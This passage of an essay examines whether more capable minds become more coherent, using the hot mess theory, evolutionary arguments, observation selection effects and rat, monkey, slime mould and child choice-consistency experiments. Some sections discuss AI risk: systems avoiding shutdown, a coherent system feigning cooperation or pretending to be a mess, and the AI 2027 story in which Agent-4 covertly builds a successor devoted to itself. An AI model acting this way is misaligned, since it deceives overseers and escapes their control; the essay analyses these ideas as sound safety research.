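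Agents may also stop well short of full coherence because they like their values as they are. A participant in the discussion of *Contra “Strong Coherence”* expected agents to resolve the conflicts they notice in things they care about a lot, but not to turn themselves into maximizers of a single utility function. Becoming one would mean overriding preferences they already have. The post's author asked a critic whether he would take a pill that turned him into such a maximizer, and most people would surely refuse.

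Another participant answered that refusing the pill might make little difference, because an agent that never changes itself can still build something more coherent. Humans are now building minds of new designs. The author replied that people can build sophisticated minds only by a search process such as training, and that such processes do not produce utility maximizers. The objection was that current ignorance is weak evidence about what people, or AI systems, will be able to design in five years. In principle, a designer could put any sufficiently capable mind inside a loop that has it evaluate plans and then carries out the best one.

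### Actions that add up

A simpler argument for the strong conclusion is that an agent with very large effects must have taken many actions whose effects did not cancel out. For example, building a railway across a continent requires surveyors, steelworkers and bankers to contribute to the same line for years. One commenter concluded that completing a task requires coherence, but having a mind does not. The longer and more varied a task is, the more closely anything that completes it will resemble an agent with that task as its goal.

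This is true, but it requires little coherence. Suppose a mind takes 10,000 actions, each of which moves the world one step toward or away from some outcome. If the actions are random, they mostly cancel out, and the typical result is about 100 steps in one direction or the other. If every action is aimed correctly, the result is 10,000 steps toward the outcome. If 55% push toward it and 45% push away, the result is 1,000 steps toward it. At that ratio, a mind needs 100,000 actions to match the perfectly aimed one, which a fast machine may easily manage. Large effects are therefore evidence of a high G, but we need more information to tell whether a high C produced them.

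The coherence may also lie in each project rather than in whoever carries it out. A freelance engineer can spend four careful years on a dam and the next four on a campaign to have it removed. Each project is well organized, but together they achieve nothing. An AI system could likewise finish every task people give it without having any aim that connects the tasks. Some people who doubt that capable minds become coherent still accept that a *process* must be coherent if it achieves something over a long time. They reject only the further claim that the machine itself must have a single lasting goal.

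A system good enough at difficult work might also be good at pursuing its own goals, if both require the same skills. Soares argued along these lines in a discussion of how AI capabilities might suddenly become general. He thought that many kinds of training teach an AI system the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. A commenter accepted that solving scientific problems has such a structure, and that pursuing goals coherently, for instance by avoiding being shut down, has another. The commenter then asked for the strongest reason to think that AI systems will not learn something close to the first structure well before the second.

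The commenter drew an analogy with physics. Mass and energy are equivalent, but making one kilogram of matter takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules even with perfect efficiency, which is the whole output of a one-gigawatt power station for nearly three years. Someone living before the industrial revolution who knew only of the equivalence might have wrongly predicted that people who learned to use enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. Good science and coherent goals could likewise have a common basis and still arrive decades apart.

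Even if coherence does come eventually, the strong conclusion leaves open the level of capability at which it appears. The threshold doesn't help us estimate that level, and the arguments from selection and self-correction help very little. Scientific work requires some coherence, because a researcher who forgets the hypothesis halfway through an experiment will make little progress. But a laboratory can make up for much of a researcher's incoherence with protocols, notebooks and supervisors.

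### The first AI system at its own threshold

A further weakness of the threshold inference is that its reasoning also applies to AI. Humans were barely capable of starting a civilization when they did so. For the same reason, the first AI system to accomplish some other great task, such as running a programme of scientific research without human help, will probably be barely capable of it. If barely reaching a threshold makes humans incoherent, it should make this system incoherent too.

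Suppose the task in the formula requires G = 10. A developer improves its systems step by step, so the first system to succeed will have a G only slightly above 10. That system may be any of the three far more capable minds in the table. A defender of premise 2 who expects the species at G = 1 to be incoherent has to explain why the machine at G = 10 would not be.

AI may overshoot the minimum capability needed for takeoff. In the hazard model of takeoff, the most likely level for takeoff is the one where the yearly hazard equals v/s, so this level is higher when capability rises faster. If AI capability rises 1,000 times as fast as human capability did, and the hazard at each level stays the same, this level rises by s·ln 1,000. With s = 0.5, that is about 3.5 units, or as much as evolution adds in roughly 350,000 years. AI capability also jumps from one model to the next, and a jump can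 carry a system well past the minimum.

But machines also work fast. If a capable AI system is 1,000 times as likely as humans to begin the task in any given year, the two effects cancel out and the overshoot disappears. Which effect is larger depends on the task. A system might begin a piece of mathematics within minutes of becoming able to do it, but might have to wait years for permission and equipment to build a factory.

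A defender can also say that incoherence comes from low capability in general, not from barely reaching a particular goal. This avoids the objection, but it no longer relies on humans being near the threshold. The defender is then only claiming that coherence increases with capability beyond the human level, which is what the argument was supposed to support.

The symmetry matters in practice because the first dangerously capable systems may also determine what happens next. One commenter on the hot mess theory said he was planning for a world in which AI systems are, at least initially, about as much of a mess as humans, and that using such systems to end the most urgent risks would be a great achievement. The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story about AI systems taking over AI research, describes a later stage in which the fictional Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and cannot decide which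 are its real goals. It puts off the question and builds a successor with one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. In that story an incoherent system produces a coherent one, so the first system's incoherence is only briefly reassuring.

### Less coherent and more dangerous

The arguments so far concern whether far more capable minds would be coherent. The commenter who wrote the parody in which amoebas expect humans to be too disorganized to hurt them challenges the assumption that the answer settles how dangerous such minds are. The commenter says the hot mess argument needs a hidden premise, that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. That premise is false, because a careless person can break a thermostat even though the thermostat pursues its one temperature with perfect consistency.

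The formula shows how incoherent a more intelligent mind would have to be to be harmless. A mind with I = 20 has ten times the raw intelligence of a human, so it would be less effective than a human only if its C were below 0.05, a tenth of the human value.

The commenter granted that a weaker premise might be true, namely that an incoherent agent is less dangerous than its power alone suggests. But anyone relying on this premise has to say how fast incoherence grows with power and how much of the danger it removes. They also risk counting incoherence twice, because people usually judge an agent's power by what it achieves, and its achievements already reflect whatever it wastes. In the formula, anyone who has estimated G this way has already allowed for C.

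The commenter also compared the situation to insurance. Suppose the cost of each policy varies by about £1,000 around its average, independently of the others. With 100 policies, the insurer's total cost typically varies by £10,000, or £100 per policy. With 10,000 policies, it varies by £100,000, or only £10 per policy. The larger insurer's costs are steadier relative to its size, but its worst year is much worse. Similarly, a more powerful agent can do more damage by accident even if some tendency toward disorder cancels out a larger share of what it does.

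Incoherent agents can also want power. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 commentary, imagines giving the US Congress, or a person chosen at random, the ability to achieve almost anything. Neither is very coherent, but both would probably take steps that help with many different goals, such as holding on to their new ability. Money and security are useful to a mind even if its aims keep changing. A reader of the commentary pointed out that humans constantly sabotage themselves and yet decide the fate of gorillas and trees.

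Incoherence might change the kind of harm and how much warning people get. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a coherent system with subtly wrong goals could seem cooperative until it turned on people, whereas an incoherent one would reveal its faults at every stage of development. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* questions whether anyone found it obvious, at every stage, that the image generator DALL-E 2 was incoherent, and adds that a very clever and coherent system could pretend to be a mess. Sohl-Dickstein did not claim that incoherence guarantees safety, and in a later exchange he said that people losing control of a collection of hot messes seemed worryingly plausible to him.

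## What a single lineage can show

The human case is enough to show that civilization does not require high relative coherence, since people regularly abandon projects such as novels and have still built cities, vaccines and computers.

But one case cannot show how coherence changes with capability, because a single point doesn't determine a slope. In the illustrative formula from the previous section, humans have a raw intelligence of 2 and a coherence of 0.5. A line from that point could rise to full coherence at an intelligence of 20, stay flat, or fall to 0.1, and all three would fit the human case. Sohl-Dickstein started from the human case, but he needed judgments about other animals, institutions and machines to find a trend, and he accepted that the trend might break down at some level of intelligence.

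Billions of people differ in capability, but they all have much the same brain and the same evolutionary history, so a trend among them covers only a narrow range.

### Who gets to ask the question

The human case is also subject to an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate it with two scenarios. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it requires such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both scenarios, every civilization that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Its evolution on Earth therefore cannot show which scenario is true.

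It is also unsurprising that humans were the first species on Earth to build a civilization. Anyone who asks why a species built a civilization belongs to a species that built one, and usually to the first on its planet, because the first tends to prevent others from doing the same. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Most civilizations would therefore have no comparably intelligent neighbours, even if such neighbours could evolve quite easily.

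This kind of blocking may be common in evolution. Bacteria evolved the ability to live on light at least twice, by very different routes. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* attributes the small number of origins to competition, since the first two groups filled the available niches. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that humans may similarly have "pulled up the ladder" behind them. They add that a trait can look unique because the other lineages that had it died out. Even an industrial civilization hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no evidence that researchers could recognize today, though there is no sign that one existed.

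The fact that humans came first is therefore not evidence that they are far more capable than civilization requires. It also doesn't count against the threshold claim, because the argument from slow evolution applies to the first civilization on any planet.

The selection effect guarantees only the traits that a civilization needs. Observers must be coherent enough to have built one, but they need not be incoherent in other ways. Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example of a trait that observers can do without. Suppose it exists on either 1% or 100% of planets like Earth, and the two possibilities initially seem equally likely. Finding it on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first. Human incoherence is informative in the same way. If either 10% or 90% of newly civilized species are incoherent, the human case favours 90% by nine to one. But it is evidence only about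 newly civilized species, and the threshold inference is about minds far beyond that stage.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* also assumes that humans are typical. If a much easier evolutionary route to intelligent life existed than the human one, most civilizations would have taken it, and humans probably would have too. Similar reasoning suggests that coherence was not a very large advantage in starting a civilization. Suppose coherent and incoherent species are equally common, but the coherent ones are nine times as likely to start a civilization. Only a tenth of civilizations would then have incoherent founders, and humans would belong to that minority. More likely, coherence helps less than this, or coherent species are rare.

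Philosophers disagree about the rules for such reasoning. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom compare self-sampling with the Self-Indication Assumption using a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people on heads or 1,000 on tails, each in a numbered room. A woman learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, she should be about 99% confident of heads, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. The Self-Indication Assumption gives extra weight to tails because tails would create more people, which brings her confidence in heads back to 50%.

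The choice of rule greatly affects how easily intelligence seems to evolve. Someone who starts out undecided between Shulman and Bostrom's two scenarios and accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should consider the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. But the choice doesn't affect the coherence question as long as the competing hypotheses predict the same number of civilizations, as they do in the example below.

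### A Bayesian example

Let H1 be the hypothesis that incoherence fades well above the threshold, and H2 the hypothesis that it persists. Suppose someone starts with 50% confidence in each. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Near the threshold, both hypotheses give a species a 0.9 probability of being incoherent. Far above it, H1 gives 0.3 and H2 still gives 0.9. If p is the person's confidence that humans are near the threshold, Bayes' rule gives their confidence in H2 after they take human incoherence into account:

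P(H2) = 0.9 ÷ [0.9 + 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)]

| Confidence in the threshold claim | Confidence in H2 after observing human incoherence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 50% |

The more confident someone is in the threshold claim, the less the human case should change their view, and if they are certain of the claim, the human case is no evidence either way.

However, no degree of confidence in the threshold claim brings H2 below 50%. Human incoherence would be evidence that more capable minds are coherent only if species near the threshold were more likely to be incoherent under H1 than under H2. A defender might argue that they are, because a trait that improves with capability should be especially poor near the threshold. But if the probability of incoherence there were 0.95 under H1 instead of 0.9, even someone certain of the threshold claim would only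 go from 50% to 49% confidence in H2.

The example also assumes premise 2. Without it, the human case would count for more.

It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. In this example, human incoherence is itself some evidence that humans are near the threshold, because incoherence is more common there on average. Someone who starts with 60% confidence in the threshold claim should have 69% after observing that humans are incoherent. But if they then use 69% as p in the formula, they will get 56% for H2 instead of the correct 58%. The value of p has to come from other evidence, such as the pace of evolution and the history of farming.

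### Neanderthals and Denisovans

The other large-brained humans are the closest thing to a second case. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and Denisovans were an Asian population that researchers identified mainly from DNA. Both shared ancestors with modern humans within roughly the past million years, and both interbred with them.

*The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an essay by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, explains why our close relatives tell us little about how easily intelligence evolves. Intelligent species tend to have intelligent relatives, because they inherit much of their ability from the same ancestors. The intelligence of chimpanzees and gorillas therefore did not arise independently of ours. This applies even more strongly to Neanderthals. If they were as incoherent as modern humans, both might have inherited the trait from a common ancestor.

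Close relatives are more useful for locating the threshold. Neanderthals resembled modern humans in so many ways that, if they were unable to farm, they must have lacked a fairly specific ability. Anissimov used extinct hominins in this way. However, Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, long before the stable climate of the Holocene, so they may have lacked farms only because they never had the same opportunity.

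According to Mills and colleagues, human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If Neanderthals could have farmed, either the ability evolved twice or the ancestor they shared with modern humans already had it. If the ancestor had it, humans could be up to 10 units above the minimum in the hazard model, out of about 60 since the split from chimpanzees.

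None of this shows how coherent Neanderthals were. A well-made spear shows that its maker could finish a spear, but not whether he worked against his own plans over the following months.

### Octopuses, dolphins and crows

Animals outside the human line provide much more independent evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, according to Shulman and Bostrom. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless use tools and communicate visually, and an untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

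Armstrong combined two such cases to show how far evolution can go without extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and dolphins was a small mammal from the time of the dinosaurs, which Armstrong assumed was less intelligent than a modern octopus. On that assumption, evolution took the octopus line from a worm to at least that mammal's level of intelligence, and the dolphin line from that mammal to a dolphin's level. Neither step was necessary for humans to exist and ask about them, because both happened outside the human line.

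The argument treats intelligence as a single scale, and Armstrong acknowledged that octopuses may have little social intelligence. He suggested repeating the argument with distantly related, highly social animals, such as certain insects. This helps, but civilization requires several abilities in the same animal. Evolving social skills in an ant and problem-solving in an octopus might be much easier than evolving both in one species.

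Shulman and Bostrom add that similar behaviour can come from very different brains. A chess program beats people at chess, but its methods are hard to adapt to other tasks, and an octopus's brain might be just as hard to extend to human-level thought. The shared ancestor could also have had a rare feature that later made intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but they all depend on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. In slides on the same subject, Shulman leaves three possibilities open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step from animals like crows and chimpanzees is hard, or the ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

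The threshold claim is weaker if the last step was hard, because a lucky leap could have carried humans well past the minimum. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a model in which evolution had to complete several very unlikely steps before Earth became uninhabitable. On planets where evolution succeeds, these steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over billions of years, so they infer that at most one is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees split. Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no such steps, and that the timing of human evolution depended on when Earth's environment became suitable. This would favor the threshold claim, but they do not say they have disproved the older model.

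Tests of how consistently animals choose might reveal a trend in coherence from octopuses up to humans, but no living animal can show whether that trend continues above the human level.

These animals may also have failed to build a civilization for reasons unrelated to coherence. One commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that octopuses die after mating, so they cannot pass a culture on to their young. Another replied that octopuses that did not mate could raise and teach their siblings' offspring. Neither commenter suggested that octopuses failed because they had conflicting goals.

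### Was evolution a climb?

The usual argument for the threshold claim is that evolution slowly increased capability, and humans were the first species to reach the level that civilization requires. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* defends a version of this view. It describes evolution as adding increasingly complex species, and places humans at the top of the hierarchy, partly because of their language and culture.

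Arold (2021) argues in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* that the evidence for a general trend toward larger brains is weak and has many exceptions. Species have instead repeatedly spread into the same niches, and have evolved difficult features such as flight and echolocation several times. If the kind of intelligence that leads to advanced technology were so useful, and evolution only had to progress far enough to produce it, other lineages should have evolved it too.

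According to Arold, many lineages had the raw materials for human-level intelligence. Animals as different as sea otters and crows use tools, and some small dinosaurs walked on two legs and had grasping hands. The human brain is more or less an enlarged primate brain, and it is larger mainly because the rapid growth of the fetal brain continues into infancy. Yet other intelligent lineages stayed below the human level, often for many millions of years.

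Arold's explanation is that human-like intelligence usually does more harm than good, because it seems to require a complicated emotional and social life, which has its own drawbacks. Capuchin monkeys, for instance, are clever enough to get food that most other animals cannot reach. But they also spend a lot of time harassing other animals and playing harmful games such as poking each other's eyeballs, and their main cause of death is fighting with other capuchins. Humans may have avoided this problem because their brains grew very quickly, and for other reasons, while they lived at densities of only about ten people per 100 square kilometres, where rivalry within the species would have done less damage.

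This is speculative, and Arold offers the capuchins only as an anecdote. The long wait for human-level intelligence may also have other explanations, such as Boyd and Richerson's argument that imitation is a disadvantage until there is enough worth imitating. Humans arrived too recently to have caused the wait by blocking their rivals. But the wait is still weaker evidence than it seems because of the selection effect: the first civilization on any planet will find that every other lineage before it fell short.

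If Arold is right, the threshold inference has two problems. First, a species that rushed across a barrier might have ended up well above the minimum. Second, human incoherence might come from the emotional and social life that helped intelligence evolve, in which case a far more capable species that evolved the same way could be just as incoherent. A mind with a different origin might be less incoherent, but its distance from the threshold would not be the reason.

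### What a second civilization would settle

A second species that had only just started a civilization would test premise 2. If it were highly coherent, being near the minimum would look like a poor explanation for human incoherence. If it were also incoherent, premise 2 would gain support, especially if the species descended from octopuses rather than Neanderthals. Neither result would show how coherence changes with capability, because both species would be about equally capable.

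A second species would be more informative if it were built very differently from humans. *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?* (Chorost, 2015) asks whether an insect colony could think as a single mind. Chorost concludes that colonies like those on Earth could not, because they have no long-term memory. A scent trail, for example, holds information about food only until it evaporates. He then imagines larvae that touch through the walls of a honeycomb and pass signals to one another, much as neurons do. He considers this possible but does not argue that it is likely. If such colonies built a civilization and also kept undermining their own plans, it would be harder to blame the same problem in humans on primate emotions.

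To measure the slope, researchers would need a species far above the minimum. One possibility is a sea animal that became much more capable than humans before its descendants moved onto land and learned to use fire. In the Bayesian example, someone with 60% confidence in the threshold claim has 58% confidence that incoherence persists. Finding such a species incoherent would raise the 58% to 80%, and finding it coherent would lower it to 16%.

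## Whether more capable animals and people are more coherent

Finding a trend in coherence requires comparing many kinds of creature, or many people. Researchers have asked people how coherent various entities seem, and have also offered animals and people a series of choices to check whether the choices contradict one another. People's opinions suggest that coherence falls as intelligence rises. The choices show no clear trend between species and a modest rise in coherence with ability among people.

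### A survey of opinion

Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey in 2023 to test his hot mess theory. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, all with a PhD or working toward one, and most with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments, for a total of 60 entities. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also listed the organisms. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each of them.

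He asked the intelligence group to judge what each entity was capable of and to ignore how well it used that capability (I rather than G in the formula G = I × C). He asked the coherence group the three-part question described earlier, presenting a single utility function, consistent goals and a lack of self-sabotage as different ways of saying the same thing. He told them to judge machine learning models by how they behave in use, not during training.

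When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings, the entities that one group considered more intelligent were those the other group considered less coherent. This was true within each category. At the same level of judged intelligence, though, participants ranked machine learning models as far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution keeps extra intelligence only when an animal uses it to survive and reproduce, but that it does not necessarily favour coherence.

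The people who ranked intelligence largely agreed, even about entities from different categories, but those who ranked coherence often disagreed widely. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the trend was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the averages. But averaging removes only random differences of opinion, so if six people understood the question in six ways, their average does not measure any one thing. He called the survey a pilot experiment with suggestive results and accepted that the disagreement should make people suspicious of what the survey measured.

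The list of people also covered a narrow range of intelligence, from roughly the median upward, because the participant who compiled it was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid.

### Why simple things look coherent

Several readers of the survey objected that people tend to call something coherent when it is only simple. One imagined putting an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A rat in the same box would soon learn to pull the lever, while the oak would not pull it even when short of water. But the oak seems more coherent than the rat because a short description covers nearly everything it does. Similarly, a thermostat seems to pursue its target temperature perfectly, but only in the conditions its designers planned for. If someone opens a window, it will keep the heating on while the heat escapes.

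More capable agents have more ways to fall short of their own best performance, and observers notice these failures more easily than the things a simple agent could never have done. For example, a person who leaves a window open with the heating on looks disorganized because we know that person could have closed it, but we don't judge the thermostat that way.

Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a related doubt. Crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones but look less coherent because people understand the reasons for fewer of a crow's actions.

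Participants may also have pictured different things. A reader questioned whether a single ant is coherent at all, since ants depend on their colonies to behave reasonably, and a misplaced scent trail can make an ant walk in circles. Someone who pictured the colony would probably have ranked "ant" much higher than someone who pictured one ant.

The way organizations were selected for the list could have produced the trend by itself. Suppose intelligence and coherence are unrelated among 100 organizations, so that 25 have both qualities, 25 only intelligence, 25 only coherence and 25 neither. If an organization needs at least one of the two to become well known, the 25 with neither never make the list. Among the remaining 75, only half of the intelligent organizations are coherent, while all of the unintelligent ones are. Intelligence and coherence are then negatively related among well-known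 organizations, even though they are unrelated among organizations in general. The same could be true of famous people. This explanation is much less likely for the plants and animals, which do not have to be successful to be listed.

Sohl-Dickstein proposed replacing opinions with measurements. A researcher could find the resource that most limits an animal, such as time or food, and measure how much of it the animal uses for activities unrelated to survival and reproduction. But the researcher would have to decide whether play counts as waste or as learning. Economists have a narrower test that avoids such decisions because it does not assume what an agent should want.

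### Choices that contradict each other

The test is called *revealed preference* because researchers infer what someone prefers from what they choose. Suppose a girl has £8 to spend on juice and crisps on Monday and another £8 on Tuesday. On Monday, juice costs £2 a box and crisps cost £1 a bag. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped.

| | What she buys | Cost | What the other day's basket would have cost |
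|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 juices, 2 crisps | £8 | £7 |
| Tuesday | 2 juices, 3 crisps | £8 | £7 |

On Monday she turns down Tuesday's basket although it is £1 cheaper, so she must prefer Monday's. On Tuesday she turns down Monday's basket although it is now cheaper, so she must prefer Tuesday's. If she always likes more of both snacks, no utility function fits both choices.

The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that involve a longer chain of choices. Nitsch et al. (2022) explain that someone who accepts a higher cost to get one thing instead of another should never choose the second over the first when the first costs no more. Some sensible utility function could have produced a set of choices if and only if the set satisfies GARP.

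Economists also measure how serious the violations are. For any number e between 0 and 1, they count a choice as evidence of a preference only if

e × (cost of what the person chose) ≥ cost of the alternative.

The efficiency index is the largest e at which no contradictions remain. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The girl scores 7/8, or 0.875, so she is wasting about 12% of her money.

GARP is a limited test of coherence. It would detect the tenant's circular preferences, but not the changes of mind of the man who gives up his novel every February, unless they showed up in the choices researchers gave him.

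### Rats, pigeons and monkeys

The economist John Kagel and his colleagues gave rats and pigeons a budget of lever presses, with each lever delivering a different food or drink. They changed the prices by changing how much each press delivered, and kept each arrangement for about two weeks so that the animals' habits could settle. When a good became more expensive, the animals got enough extra presses to keep buying what they had bought before. A consistent animal should then never buy more of that good. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) reports that 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons bought less of it. The rest may have been consistent too, since buying the same amount is not a contradiction.

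In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to exchange metal tokens for food. Three monkeys first divided 12 tokens between apples and either grapes or gelatin. The experimenters then halved the price of apples and cut the budget to 9 or 10 tokens. All three monkeys took more apple than before, as the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires.

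This test was easy to pass. A monkey that gave half its tokens to each experimenter without thinking would have got 6 pieces of apple from 12 tokens at the old price and 9 pieces from 9 tokens at the new one. One monkey, AG, went from 6.1 to 9.0. AG may have had preferences that happened to fit this pattern, or may not have been paying attention, and the experimenters later dropped it from the study because it had stopped responding. The other two monkeys clearly responded to prices, increasing the share of their tokens spent on apples from 47% to 69% and from 42% to 64%.

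Five monkeys then faced gambles. They were good at judging which gamble gave more food. When one experimenter always gave one piece of apple and another gave one or two pieces with equal probability, the monkeys made 87% of their trades with the second. But their choices also depended on how the experimenters presented the food. In the next experiment, both experimenters gave one or two pieces with equal probability, but one displayed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other displayed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the experimenter who sometimes added a piece in 71% of trades. When both experimenters always gave one piece, the monkeys chose the experimenter who displayed one piece over the experimenter who displayed two in 79% of trades.

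People show the same bias, called *loss aversion*, weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be older than the last common ancestor of humans and capuchins, which lived about 40 million years ago. If so, at least one well-known human inconsistency did not arise because humans are only just capable enough to build civilization, since far less capable animals have it too. They also cite theoretical work in which biases like this arise from the way evolution motivates animals to reproduce. A bias with that origin need not disappear as a species becomes more capable.

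Rats and pigeons facing gambles deviated from the standard theory in different ways, and loss aversion did not explain their errors. Chen and colleagues point out that a choice between two levers gives an animal little chance to show the subtler human biases, so these results don't establish that rats and pigeons are more rational than monkeys.

### The effect of a decoy

Another test is to add an option that nobody should want. If a diner prefers fish to chicken, adding an unappetizing third dish to the menu should not make her prefer the chicken. People often fail this test, and shops exploit this, for example by listing a £1,000 bottle of wine so that a £25 bottle looks more reasonable.

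The slime mould *Physarum* fails it too, though it is a single cell without a brain. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds a choice between a patch of 3% oatmeal in the dark and a patch of 5% oatmeal under bright light, which harms them. The slime moulds moved toward each equally often. The researchers then added a patch of 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is worse than the 3% patch. The slime moulds mostly ignored it, but about 80% of them now went to the 3% patch and about 20% to the 5% patch.

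Slime moulds choose better when they don't have to make trade-offs. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on their behaviour, reports that they consistently choose the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as nutritional value or brightness.

The evidence on birds is mixed. Bateson (2002) trained starlings to choose among three food sources, one with the same reward on every visit, one whose reward varied somewhat, and one whose reward varied a lot. Overall, the birds' preferences were not circular, and adding a third source did not make them choose either of the first two more often. But National Geographic lists starlings, along with hummingbirds and honeybees, among the animals that value an option by comparing it with the other options available.

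*Temnothorax* ants choose a nest site together. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies split about evenly between two nests, and adding an inferior third nest did not change their choices. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, found that ants choosing alone switched their preference between two nests after encountering an unattractive decoy, while whole colonies did not.

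An ant colony can achieve far more than a single ant, so this looks like a case of coherence rising with capability. Sasaki and Pratt attribute the colony's coherence to its division of work, since no ant has to weigh all the options. But dividing up a decision is not enough to make it consistent. A slime mould also decides collectively, as each part of the cell contracts faster near food and slower near light and pushes the whole in one direction or another, yet its choices can be inconsistent.

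Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, explain the difference with a mathematical model in which an option attracts more support the more it already has. Weak feedback spreads the group across all the options. In one case with three options, only 36% of the group settled on the best one and 32% on each of the others, while in another case 96% chose the best. Very strong feedback locks the group into whichever option gets ahead early, even if it is a poor one. The best strength is in between and depends on the number of options, so feedback that suits a choice between two options will be poorly suited to three. Adding a decoy can therefore shift the group's preferences even though the group follows the same rule.

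Nicolis and colleagues argue that slime moulds have strong feedback, because the tubes they grow toward food build up quickly. The ants' feedback is weak at first, because scouts lead nestmates to a new site one at a time. If this explanation is right, consistency in such tests depends on how a system reaches decisions rather than on how capable it is. The human brain may show the same effect, because in many models of it, groups of neurons gather support for competing options. A mind much more capable than a human's could therefore be more or less susceptible to decoys, depending on its design.

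### Why complexity makes consistency harder

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that the rules of rational choice are easier for simple minds to follow, which is why humans break rules that simpler animals keep. He said humans find them harder because they consider more of the context, respond to what an option symbolizes as well as what it delivers, and judge their own desires and sometimes struggle against them.

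A guest who takes a biscuit from a full plate may refuse the last one, while a pigeon would eat it. The guest's choices look contradictory only if we describe the options as "biscuit" and "no biscuit". They make sense if we describe one of them as "taking the last biscuit in front of the hosts". A better description doesn't remove the conflict in a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. That conflict depends on having an opinion about one's own desires, so an animal without such opinions can't have it.

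Stanovich's explanation competes with premise 2, the claim that we should expect minds near the minimum capability needed for civilization to be incoherent. If humans are inconsistent because they notice more and want more complicated things than pigeons do, a far more capable mind might be even more inconsistent. It might also be better at resolving these inconsistencies, but that would need a separate argument.

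Complexity cannot be the only cause of incoherence. A slime mould has no social norms to follow and no views about its own desires, yet adding a decoy option changes its choices as reliably as it changes a diner's choice of wine. Simple systems can be inconsistent because they use crude shortcuts, and complex ones because they respond to more things. Across species, coherence could fall, rise, or do one and then the other as capability increases.

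### Children and adults

Comparisons among people are easier to interpret, because everyone can take the same test. Harbaugh and colleagues gave 11 lists to 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 university students. Each list offered three to seven combinations of juice boxes and bags of crisps. Participants marked their favourite combination on every list and received one of their choices at the end, so they had reason to answer honestly.

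| | Average number of GARP violations | Participants with no violations | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 7 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Age 11 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| University students | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choices, weighted by how often people made each choice | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Even the youngest children were much more consistent than chance. Consistency improved greatly between ages 7 and 11 and then hardly changed, although the students were older and a more select group in mathematical ability.

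Harbaugh and colleagues had mathematics scores for 37 of the sixth graders. Those with higher scores made fewer violations, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. One mathematics score may be too crude a measure of ability, since a later experiment with children measured several kinds of intelligence and found significant effects when the analysis treated them separately. Practice may also matter. In another experiment, people who took part in a market for sports collectibles made nearly three fewer violations on average than the other subjects, though the test was unrelated to that market.

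The share of people who fail depends heavily on the test. Harbaugh and colleagues cite one study in which 24 of 42 students violated GARP when choosing among many goods, and another in which 9% of 142 students did so when deciding how much money to share. So a rat's score on one test can't be compared directly with a student's score on another.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) is the largest study of adults. Its 1,182 participants came from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant chose online 25 times how to divide points between two accounts, at prices that changed every time. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account at random, and the participant was paid €0.25 for each point in that account.

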